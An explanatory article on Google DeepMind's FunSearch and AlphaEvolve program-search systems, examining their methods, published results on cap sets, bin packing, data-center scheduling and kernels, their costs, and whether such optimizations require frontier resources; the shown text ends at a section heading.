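# AlphaEvolve and FunSearch: do consequential AI-discovered optimizations need frontier resources?

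## What are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and what are they said to prove?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are two Google DeepMind systems that search for better computer programs. In both, a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to write both) proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the changed program, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. Systems like these are called evolutionary coding agents. Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 with new results in pure mathematics, and AlphaEvolve in May 2025 with more mathematical results and several improvements to Google's own computing.

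AlphaEvolve has since become a product. According to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), the system is now a core component of the company's infrastructure, and outside firms such as the payments company Klarna have used it on their own programs. Google Cloud first offered it to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and opened it to customers generally in July 2026.

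Google, which produced these results, has some of the strongest language models in the world and an enormous number of computers. How the method works partly determines whether a group with neither could have found the same programs.

### The loop

A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is the code that runs a program and returns its score. The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), explains that the method suits problems where scoring an answer is easy but finding a good one is hard. One of its examples is bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a rule must put each into a bin while keeping the number of bins small. Counting the bins is trivial, but nobody knows the best rule.

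The starting program can be very crude. In AlphaEvolve, the user places markers around the parts of the code that may change, and the rest stays fixed. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on that system, give the loop in six lines of pseudocode:

1. `parent_program, inspirations = database.sample()`. The search framework, meaning all the machinery around the language model, draws one earlier program to improve and several others to serve as examples.
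2. `prompt = prompt_sampler.build(parent_program, inspirations)`. It combines these into a prompt, the text that goes to the model, along with their scores, instructions and any background from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. `diff = llm.generate(prompt)`. The model writes a list of edits. Each edit pairs a piece of the existing code with its replacement.
4. `child_program = apply_diff(parent_program, diff)`. The edits turn the parent into a new candidate program.
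5. `results = evaluator.execute(child_program)`. The evaluator runs the candidate and scores it. It can start with small, easy tests and go on to costly ones only if the candidate does well.
6. `database.add(child_program, results)`. The candidate and its scores go into the store, and the loop begins again.

The white paper illustrates a single turn with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current version, with 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier one with 79.6%. The model's reply doubles the network's blocks from three to six and changes the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network during training. Many such steps can add up to a substantial redesign. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices took 15 successive changes.

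FunSearch uses a simpler version of the same loop. Its prompt normally contains two earlier versions of one function, ordered by score, followed by the header of a third version for the model to complete. The model does not change during the search in either system.

Language models often produce plausible code that is wrong, so the evaluator discards any candidate that crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid answer. Each failure uses only one call to the model and one test, so the model can fail most of the time and still be useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". A modest model with many attempts might therefore do as well as a strong model with few, if the evaluator is reliable and needs little compute.

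In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare searching for a program that constructs a mathematical object, such as a graph with certain properties, with ordinary local search, which starts from a random graph and adds or removes single edges for as long as the score improves. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing an edge, so a search among programs tests thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. They argue that this often works because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the mediocre ones on which local search gets stuck often do not.

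When scoring a candidate takes very little compute, brute force still has an advantage, so AlphaEvolve's users have it evolve programs that are themselves search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model then leads to a fast search through millions of objects, with ordinary processors doing much of the work.

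### How the search avoids getting stuck

A loop that always started from its single best program would soon stall, because often no small change improves that program, even though a quite different program would do better. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, compare this to a landscape where a search may first have to cross a low valley to reach a higher peak. Both of Google DeepMind's systems therefore keep a variety of programs, including some that are not the best.

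FunSearch does this with "islands", populations of programs that start from the same program and evolve separately. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on every test input, and picks a group before it picks a program. The probability of picking group *i*, whose overall score is *s<sub>i</sub>*, is

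P<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>/T), with T = T<sub>0</sub>(1 − (n mod N)/N),

where *n* is the number of programs on the island, and *T<sub>0</sub>* and *N* are settings. When *T* is high, weaker groups have a fair chance. As the island fills up, *T* falls and the choice concentrates on the highest scores, until *n* reaches a multiple of *N* and *T* jumps back to its starting value. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs have better odds.

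AlphaEvolve combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, a search method by Mouret and Clune. In their example of robot design, MAP-Elites divides designs into a grid by height and weight and keeps the fastest robot in each cell, so a tall, heavy robot survives even if a short, light one is faster. A later change to the tall robot may produce the fastest design yet for another cell. For programs, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and code complexity as examples of what the grid might use.

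Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database only as "inspired by" a combination of MAP-Elites and islands, so anyone who rebuilds the system has to work out the details of this part themselves. They also report that scoring programs on several measures often helps even when only one of them matters. They suggest that variety may again be the reason, because programs that excel in different ways give the model a wider range of examples.

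### How the two systems differ

The white paper compares AlphaEvolve with its predecessor on eight points.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function | A whole file of code |
| Length of evolving code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one ordinary processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
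| Candidate programs in a search | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Frontier models, with a benefit from their strength |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and detailed feedback |
| Scores to improve | One | Several at once |

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, an independent review by a computer scientist at New York University, finds most of these differences to be the normal progress from one generation of software to the next. The exception is the fall from millions of candidates to thousands, which Davis calls remarkable and would like to see explained. (Davis also doubts the row on languages, having found no experiments outside Python, but the white paper does report edits to a chip design in the hardware language Verilog and to the intermediate code of a compiler.)

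The table doesn't show whether the stronger models caused the fall in the number of candidates, because the systems also differ in their prompts, their feedback and how much code can be changed. Fewer candidates also don't necessarily mean less computing. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours on each candidate, and at that rate a few thousand candidates would take several hundred thousand hours. A million FunSearch candidates at the 20-minute limit would take about 330,000. Both totals are upper limits, and actual searches may have used far less, but they show how more testing per candidate can offset the saving from fewer calls to the model.

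### The argument for frontier resources

AlphaEvolve owes much of its reputation to two small percentages. Its programs recover 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and they cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%. What makes these figures large is the quantity they apply to. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the original announcement, points to the way each gain multiplies across the company's infrastructure. A definition of a consequential optimization follows naturally:

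consequence = fractional gain × amount of computing to which the gain applies.

A rule that saves 0.7% of computing frees the equivalent of 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million, but less than one in a fleet of a hundred. To calculate a saving, the percentage has to be multiplied by the amount of computing it applies to. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a 23% speedup of one kernel, a small program that performs a single operation on an accelerator chip, so applying the 23% to the total training time would overstate the saving. The mathematical discoveries count for little on this measure because their value does not lie in saving computing, but they still matter as evidence of what a search can find.

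With that definition, the argument for frontier resources runs as follows:

1. The consequential results from evolutionary coding agents came from Google.
2. Google obtained them with frontier models (the most capable of their time), a great deal of computing and private infrastructure.
3. Therefore consequential results of this kind need frontier models, a great deal of computing and private infrastructure.

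This argument is a reconstruction, though parts of it have appeared in print. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type. It comes close to stating the second premise when it says that such systems "typically rely on massive, closed-source models and significant computational resources". It does not accept the conclusion, since it offers its own system as an alternative.

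*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) defends something closer to the conclusion, but about a different class of discovery. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language-model design and ran tests on a small model. They concluded that the largest advances, above all the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate, because their benefits hardly appear at small scale. That reasoning does not carry over easily to AlphaEvolve's results at Google. Engineers can see a faster kernel's advantage as soon as they time it on the right chip, and they can test a scheduling rule in a simulator before any data center adopts it.

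Both premises are less firm than they look. The first premise was a fair description in 2025, but customers such as Klarna now report gains on their own systems, though they use Google's models and search framework. On the second, Davis points out that Google DeepMind did not publish how much computing, how much human time or how many attempts the results took. The white paper lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro as AlphaEvolve's models, but the scheduling rule behind the 0.7% came from an early version of the system and had been in use for over a year by May 2025, so the rule is older than either model.

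Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A company that owns frontier models and spare computers will tend to use them whether or not the task requires them. The conclusion also depends on the premise that no method using fewer resources can find programs as good, and only experiments with such methods can test that.

Such experiments have to take the resources one at a time, because "frontier resources" covers five different things:

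- Model quality is how capable the language model is. AlphaEvolve mixes two models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
- The inference budget is the money or computing that goes into running the model during a search. A weak model with many calls can cost as much as a strong one with few.
- Evaluation compute is what it takes to run and score the candidates. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiments it rose in direct proportion to the number of model calls, because every candidate had the same time limit. For other problems a single test may mean training a neural network.
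- Private data and simulators are what make a realistic score possible. Google tested scheduling rules in a simulator of its data centers, with historical records of their workloads, and tuned its kernel on the matrix sizes that its own engineers were using.
- Scale of deployment is the amount of computing on which the finished program runs.

The first four affect whether anyone finds the optimization. Scale of deployment affects what it is worth afterwards, so by the definition above, the same few lines of code can be consequential at Google and negligible at a university. Scale tends to come with private data, since whoever operates a huge fleet of machines also holds the records of what those machines do. But the discoverer need not be the operator. A small group that speeds up a widely used open-source library can improve performance on many machines it doesn't own.

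## What did FunSearch need to make its discoveries?

The FunSearch paper gives more information about the resources behind its results than Google DeepMind later published for AlphaEvolve. Its supplement includes success rates, a comparison of two language models and a cost estimate. Most of these figures concern one problem in pure mathematics.

### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors whose *n* entries are each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero modulo 3, where 3 and 6 count as 0. Geometrically, no three of them lie on a line.

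There are nine vectors with two entries, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would complete a line, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0). Each of the other four unused vectors would also complete a line, and no cap set in two dimensions has more than four members.

The largest cap sets in dimensions three to six have 9, 20, 45 and 112 vectors. Nobody knows the maximum size beyond six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10<sup>779</sup>. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 vectors, from an intricate combination of smaller cap sets, until FunSearch found one with 512.

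### Evolving one function inside a fixed skeleton

Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not ask the language model for 512 vectors, or even for a whole program. They wrote a fixed program, which they call a skeleton, and left one function in it for the model to rewrite. The skeleton works as follows:

1. It calls the function `priority` on every vector and gets a number for each.
2. It adds the vector with the highest number to the set.
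3. It strikes out every vector that would now complete a line.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no vectors remain.

The first version of `priority` returns 0 for everything, so the skeleton takes the vectors in numerical order. In two dimensions this already produces the four-member set above. In eight dimensions it produces the 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 vectors made only of 0s and 1s. The search therefore had to get from 256 vectors to more than 496.

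The skeleton makes the search much smaller. Every set it builds is a valid cap set, so no attempt fails because one vector in a list of 512 is bad. The model also writes a few lines of arithmetic that rank all 6,561 vectors at once, rather than choosing vectors one by one. Short formulas can produce only rankings with some regularity, a tiny fraction of all possible rankings.

The winning function depends heavily on whether a vector has the same entry at matching positions from its two ends. By studying it, the researchers worked out an explicit description of the 512 vectors as four groups of 128. They still don't know why the set is so large. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, say that they have no satisfying explanation and that there may be none. (Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was also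 an author of the FunSearch paper.)

### How the researchers raised the bound on capacity

The second result concerns how fast cap sets grow with dimension. If *c<sub>n</sub>* is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity is

C = sup<sub>n</sub> c<sub>n</sub><sup>1/n</sup>,

the least number that none of the values c<sub>n</sub><sup>1/n</sup> exceeds. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C. The new set gives only 512<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 2.181, which is below the 2.2180 that mathematicians had already reached by another route.

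That route uses admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into much larger ones. Like a cap set, an admissible set consists of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s. Each vector has exactly *w* nonzero entries, and no two vectors have the same set of nonzero positions. Any three vectors must have some position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order. A full-size set, written I(n, w), has one vector for every way of choosing *w* of the *n* positions.

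FunSearch first found a full I(12, 7), with 792 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group left the set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. In 24 dimensions, this cuts the number of vectors to consider from 3<sup>24</sup>, about 282 billion, to 7<sup>8</sup>, fewer than 6 million, even before applying the condition on *w*. The restricted search found a full I(15, 10), with 3,003 vectors, and then a partial set in 24 dimensions, with 237,984 vectors, which gives the bound of 2.2202.

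About four-fifths of the improvement thus came after people read a program and noticed something in it. A list of computing resources would omit this contribution, and a group without a good mathematician might have stopped at 2.2184.

The gain is small compared with the remaining gap to the best upper bound, 2.756, but larger relative to what this method can achieve. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), which established the 2.2180 bound, calculates that admissible sets built on the same six-dimensional cap sets could never give more than about 2.233. It also predicted no significant increase from simply finding more admissible sets by computer. FunSearch covered about a seventh of the distance from 2.2180 to that limit.

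### Which parts mattered, and did the model?

To find out what the search depended on, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FunSearch and ran each version five times on the full I(15, 10). Their standard model was Codey, a Google coding model that anyone could use through a public API (an interface for calling a model over the internet). They had chosen it for speed over quality. They compared it with StarCoder, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters, and with random code changes made without a language model. The runs in this comparison went up to about 2.5 million candidate programs.

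| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found all 3,003 vectors |
|---|---|
| Standard, with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt, not two | 1 of 5 |
| One island, not ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the first prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model's code ranks the whole list itself | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

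Average scores fell the most when FunSearch ran without the skeleton or without evolution. StarCoder came close to Codey. It never completed the set, but its partial sets were large enough to beat the earlier record for capacity. A group without access to any Google model could therefore have beaten that record, though by less.

Random changes to programs did much worse than a language model's changes. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set. The researchers had tuned the random changes by hand while consulting FunSearch's best programs, and they kept finding operations they had left out. So the search needed a language model, which supplied general knowledge of how people write code.

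The AlphaEvolve white paper says that FunSearch got no benefit from larger models, which is a stronger claim than the published comparison supports. The comparison covers two models, neither of them slow and powerful, and Codey did better. The FunSearch paper says only that the results were "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", given enough training on code. Five runs of each model are also too few to separate them. If the models were equally good, both successes would still come from Codey 22% of the time by chance (10 in 45).

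Better evidence on model size comes from X-evolve, which Zhai and colleagues built on FunSearch's idea of priority functions. They tested several open-weight models on a related problem about sending messages through a noisy channel. They ran each model three times and counted the calls it needed to match the best known answer. Qwen2.5 Coder, with 7 billion parameters, needed 796 calls on average. The general-purpose Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, needed 2,049, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, needed 1,488. One 8-billion-parameter model failed all three times because it did not reliably follow instructions. Three runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but larger models showed no visible advantage among those that could follow instructions.

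X-evolve also found a 512-member cap set in 3 of 5 runs, using mainly Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 4 Maverick. This was not an independent discovery, because the prompt included an instruction to look at matching positions from the two ends of the vector, the feature that makes FunSearch's program work. X-evolve did find a new symmetric admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors in 27 dimensions, which raised the capacity bound again, to 2.2203. That search relied on the symmetry from the FunSearch project, so the open-weight models extended the result by building on Google DeepMind's published work.

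Zhai and colleagues usually needed fewer than 20,000 calls to a language model, while FunSearch needed millions. Each call returns a program with several alternatives for some of its parts, and an ordinary search then tests combinations of them. The program that produced the 27-dimensional set allows about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. Much of the reduction in model calls therefore comes from shifting work to the evaluator.

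### What the searches cost

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating one admissible-set experiment of 2 million programs would take two days with 15 copies of StarCoder, each on an Nvidia A100 (a data-center chip for AI), and five ordinary servers that each run 32 evaluators. It would cost $800 to $1,400 at Google Cloud's prices and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is 0.5% of the electricity used to train StarCoder.

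The cost estimate is for StarCoder, which did not find the full set. If a run with Codey cost the same, two successes in five runs would mean a cost of $2,000 to $3,500 for each full I(15, 10).

The 512-member cap set was much harder to find. Only 4 of 140 runs reached it. Assuming that each of those runs cost as much as an admissible-set run:

- All 140 runs together cost $112,000 to $196,000.
- Each success cost $28,000 to $49,000.
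- A newcomer who wanted a 90% chance of at least one success would need 80 runs, at $64,000 to $112,000.

The assumption could make the totals too high or too low. Google DeepMind's settings gave each cap-set program 30 seconds and each admissible-set program 120 seconds, which would make cap-set runs cheaper, but a longer search would make them more expensive. The totals also leave out salaries and the cost of any problems on which FunSearch failed. Even so, the totals are within the range of an ordinary research grant.

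Conventional search took more machine-hours than FunSearch and found smaller admissible sets. The researchers gave the problem to a SAT solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. For each size of set, they ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours, or more than 51,000 solver-hours. FunSearch used an estimated 720 hours on A100s and 7,680 evaluator-hours. Without help, the solver found a full I(9, 5) and nothing larger. It reached I(11, 7) with constraints that a mathematician had designed by hand, and FunSearch reached I(12, 7).

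### Bin packing

FunSearch's practical result was a set of heuristics for bin packing. The usual heuristics are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room. Google's later rule for assigning jobs to machines deals with a similar problem.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch ten times on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. They trained on lists of 5,000 items and tested on lists of 10,000. The evolved heuristics used on average 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit and 4.20% for first fit. With a minimum of 4,000 bins, that is about 18 extra bins instead of 156 or 168. All ten runs beat both standard rules, so one run would have been enough here.

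Independent tests confirm the gain but show that it is narrow. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, first repeated the comparison on data like the training data and got nearly the same numbers. They then tested ten heuristics on 6,064 problems from 12 other datasets: three from FunSearch, two from a similar system and five designed by people. Best fit came first overall. One FunSearch heuristic came second, but the one evolved on Weibull data came last on every dataset, with an average excess of 113% against 6% for best fit. One of those datasets was also drawn from a Weibull distribution, with different settings. Adjusting the constants in the heuristics hardly helped.

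Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, question whether the problem was hard in the first place. They took two of FunSearch's heuristics apart and found roughly the same simple idea in both:

1. If the item fits in some bin with no more than *a* units left over, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that will have at least *b* units left.
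3. If there is none, open a new bin.

The rule works because those workloads contain few small items. When nearly every item is larger than 20 units, a gap of 15 will probably stay empty, so it is better to leave either almost no gap or one large enough for another item. With well-chosen values of *a* and *b*, the rule uses 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's heuristic on one of Google DeepMind's two workloads and 0.12% fewer on the other. Finding those values took minutes on a laptop.

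Herrmann and Pallez conclude that nobody had found such rules before because nobody had studied these distributions. They concede that it helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed, and they also started from FunSearch's programs. Even so, their result makes bin packing weak evidence that such discoveries need frontier resources, and not very strong evidence that they need language models. Together with the tests by Sim and colleagues, it suggests that a heuristic of this kind is most useful to someone with a large, steady workload and the data to fit a rule to it.

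Another group used FunSearch to look for packing problems on which best fit performs badly. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) presents one on which best fit needs, on average, at least 1.5 times as many bins as necessary, even when the items arrive in random order. The previous record was 1.3 times. The new result is a mathematical fact about best fit, so it doesn't depend on anyone's workload.

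### FunSearch for working mathematicians

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of FunSearch that five researchers built for mathematicians with no training in machine learning and no access to large computers. The user edits a short Python file and picks a language model from a commercial provider, which runs the model on its own machines. In most of the researchers' tests, the user's side consisted of 16 processes that requested programs and 16 that scored them. The researchers did some of the work on a Harvard University cluster.

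They tried seven models on three problems, with eight short runs for each combination. The first was the cap set problem in eight dimensions. The second was to find the largest set of whole numbers within a range of 5,000 that leaves at least one remainder unused for every prime, a problem connected with gaps between primes. The third was to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle.

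| Problem | Best result | Model that found it | Cost per run | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set | 448 | Mistral Tiny; Codestral Mamba | $0.80; $0.50 | 512 |
| Numbers and remainders | 582 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.50 | 672 |
| No isosceles triangles | 96 | GPT-4o | $20 | 110 |

None of the runs matched a record. On cap sets they did not reach the 496 known before FunSearch, although the models were recent enough that their training data could have included the record-breaking program. But the budgets were tiny. The 56 cap-set runs cost about $270 in total, or about $5 each. Each run was limited to about 2 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), enough for at most 10,000 candidate programs at 200 tokens each. FunSearch used millions of candidates per run and still failed to reach 512 in 136 of 140 runs. The low scores therefore don't show what the same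 cheap models would find with a budget like FunSearch's.

Paying more per token made little difference. GPT-4o, the most expensive model, had the best average on the triangle problem, a middling one on cap sets and one of the worst on the remainder problem. Longer runs did not help much either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs costing $4 in total beat one $25 long run on two of the problems and matched it on the third. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that a long search may get stuck on its own earlier programs, and recommend many short searches. If they are right, a larger inference budget is best spent on more independent attempts, which is consistent with the 4 successes in 140.

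The way a person sets up the problem can matter more than the model. With a small model and 30-minute runs, the triangle search reached 86 points. When the researchers changed the skeleton to build only symmetrical sets, it reached 96, the same as the best $20 run with GPT-4o. When they had the skeleton start from a full grid and remove points rather than add them, which is mathematically the same task, the evolved functions did worse on average than random choices.

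FunSearch has also helped with a question that few people had worked on, which is how large a hypercube (a many-dimensional cube) the Bruhat order contains. The Bruhat order is a standard way of arranging the permutations of *n* objects. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) reports that early experiments with the open-source FunSearch found hypercubes of much larger dimension than the mathematicians had expected. The known examples had dimension of about 1.5*n*. The final construction has dimension (*n*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *n* when *n* is a power of two. For *n* = 1,024, that is 5,120, compared with 1,534 for the earlier examples. However, Ellenberg and colleagues used AlphaEvolve for the permutations behind this final construction.

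## What did AlphaEvolve save Google, and why were small percentages worth so much?

Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers is a harder version of the bin-packing problem that Google DeepMind used to test FunSearch. AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a rule for choosing a machine for each job. Novikov and colleagues describe it along with three other improvements to Google's computing: a better way to split up matrix multiplications when training Gemini, a small change to a chip design, and a faster version of an operation that all transformers use.

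Every figure for these savings comes from Google. Davis found the gains impressive but could not evaluate them in depth because the company had published too little. Google measured the scheduling gain on its working fleet but gave no figure for the chip design.

### Job scheduling

Google's scheduling software, Borg, chooses a machine for each job in two steps, according to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015). It finds the machines that could run the job, then scores each one and picks the best.

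The score matters because a job needs several resources at once. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processor cores are idle. Engineers call those idle cores stranded. Stranding is a constant risk at Google because users can request memory by the byte and processor time by the thousandth of a core, and Verma and colleagues found little correlation between the amounts requested.

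Google's engineers had worked on this problem for years before AlphaEvolve. Borg's original rule spread jobs across all the machines, which left room for sudden increases in load but broke the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. Best fit packs jobs tightly, which hurts those whose owners underestimated what they would need. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid rule that was designed to reduce stranding and packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that some of Google's best researchers and engineers had designed its scheduling heuristics.

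AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was using at the time. Novikov and colleagues simplified the problem to two resources, processor cores (CPU) and memory. Each candidate program was a function that took a job's requirements and a machine's free capacity and returned a score. Google's data-center simulator, loaded with past snapshots from across the fleet, evaluated each candidate.

The winning function is short enough to write on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then

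score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score, alongside its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free now | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 cores, 24 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 cores, 8 GB |
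| C | 5 cores, 40 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 1 core, 32 GB |

Machine C has the worst score, 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4 = 5.25, because the job would leave 32 GB of memory with only one core to use it. Machines A and B would each have 2 GB left per core. A scores better than B because the job takes up a smaller share of it, whereas best fit would put the job on B.

Balance matters more than empty space in this formula. The terms *c* and *m* add up to at most 2. The two ratios add up to 2 when the shares are equal, and their sum grows without limit as the shares move apart. A machine that the job would fill completely scores −4. If the job's share of one resource would be more than about 3.7 times its share of the other, the machine scores below −4, no matter how empty it is.

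Novikov and colleagues tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so Google deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule keeps 0.7% of the fleet's resources from being stranded.

The function was fairly safe to deploy because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and because engineers can read it. A bad function could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to place the jobs. Novikov and colleagues say that the evolved code performed better than this approach and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, discusses five systems that test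 candidate solutions in simulators or similar setups, and AlphaEvolve is the only one with a reported production deployment.

The formula is simple enough that finding it may not have taken a very strong model. It has no constants fitted to Google's data, every term has the same weight, and an early version of AlphaEvolve found it. *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025) describes another system in which language models write placement rules, and some of those rules also combine a tight fit with a balance between CPU and memory. But a simple formula can still be hard to find, and Google's engineers had not found this one. Google DeepMind's published tests of AlphaEvolve with a weaker model cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether a weaker model could have found it.

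### Matrix multiplication for Gemini

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices that are too big for a chip's fastest memory. The kernel that does the multiplication therefore cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. The tiles have to fit in that memory, but if they are too small, the chip spends its time moving data. The best size depends on the chip, the shapes of the matrices, and the operations before and after the multiplication.

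Engineers usually choose tile sizes in one of two ways. They can run an automatic search, but they have to repeat it whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research. Or they can write a heuristic that picks sizes for any shape, which takes detailed knowledge of the kernel and the hardware. Google's experts had written such a heuristic, and Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve it.

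The evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and measured how long it took. AlphaEvolve used half of the matrix shapes collected from Google's engineers to guide its search, and the other half were used to test whether the resulting heuristic worked on other shapes. Tiling changes the order of the work but not the mathematical operation, so a bad heuristic could slow the kernel down but couldn't make its results incorrect.

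The new heuristic sped up kernels by 23% on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also saved engineers' time, although Google's accounts differ on how much. The white paper says that days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, while the announcement from Novikov and colleagues says they replaced weeks of work.

The two percentages together show roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel used. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, each run takes 1/1.23 = 0.813 of the old time, a saving of 18.7%. For a total saving of 1%, the kernel's share *s* of training time must satisfy

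s × 0.187 = 0.01, so s ≈ 5.3%.

If "23%" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share is 0.01/0.23 ≈ 4.3%. This reading fits slightly better with VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, in which Alexander Novikov said that the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would round to 1%. On the first reading, that range allows shares from 2.7% to 8%.

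Optimizing a kernel that takes 5% of training time can shorten training by at most about 5%. Choosing a good target was therefore part of the achievement, and Novikov told VentureBeat that his team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact. That requires knowing where a training run spends its time. Any developer can measure this for its own runs, but few have runs large enough to make a 1% saving worth the effort.

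### A chip design and an attention kernel

The other two cases from 2025 are weaker evidence of savings.

In one case, Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the heavily optimized design of an arithmetic circuit from the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it does. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, TPU designers confirmed it was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

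However, the white paper adds that synthesis tools, which turn a written design into a physical circuit, later found the same improvement independently. The finished chip might therefore have been just as efficient without AlphaEvolve. Making the change early can still help designers, but Google gives no figure for area, power or time saved. The announcement does not mention the synthesis tools.

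The remaining case concerns attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the parts of a text to one another. FlashAttention is a popular fast way to compute it. Before it runs, a compiler translates it through several intermediate forms into instructions for a particular chip. Engineers seldom edit these forms, which exist for debugging and have already been optimized by the compiler.

AlphaEvolve edited them directly, for one configuration of a heavily used model that runs on GPUs, the chips most AI developers use. The evaluator timed each candidate and compared its output with the original code's on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

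These figures apply to a single component, as the 23% for the matrix kernel did. If attention took a tenth of the model's running time, for example, a 1.32-fold speedup of the kernel would save 2.4% of the total. Novikov and colleagues don't report attention's actual share or the total saving, and they don't say that Google has deployed this code. So although 32% is the largest percentage of the four cases, nobody outside Google can tell what it was worth.

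### Why small percentages were worth so much

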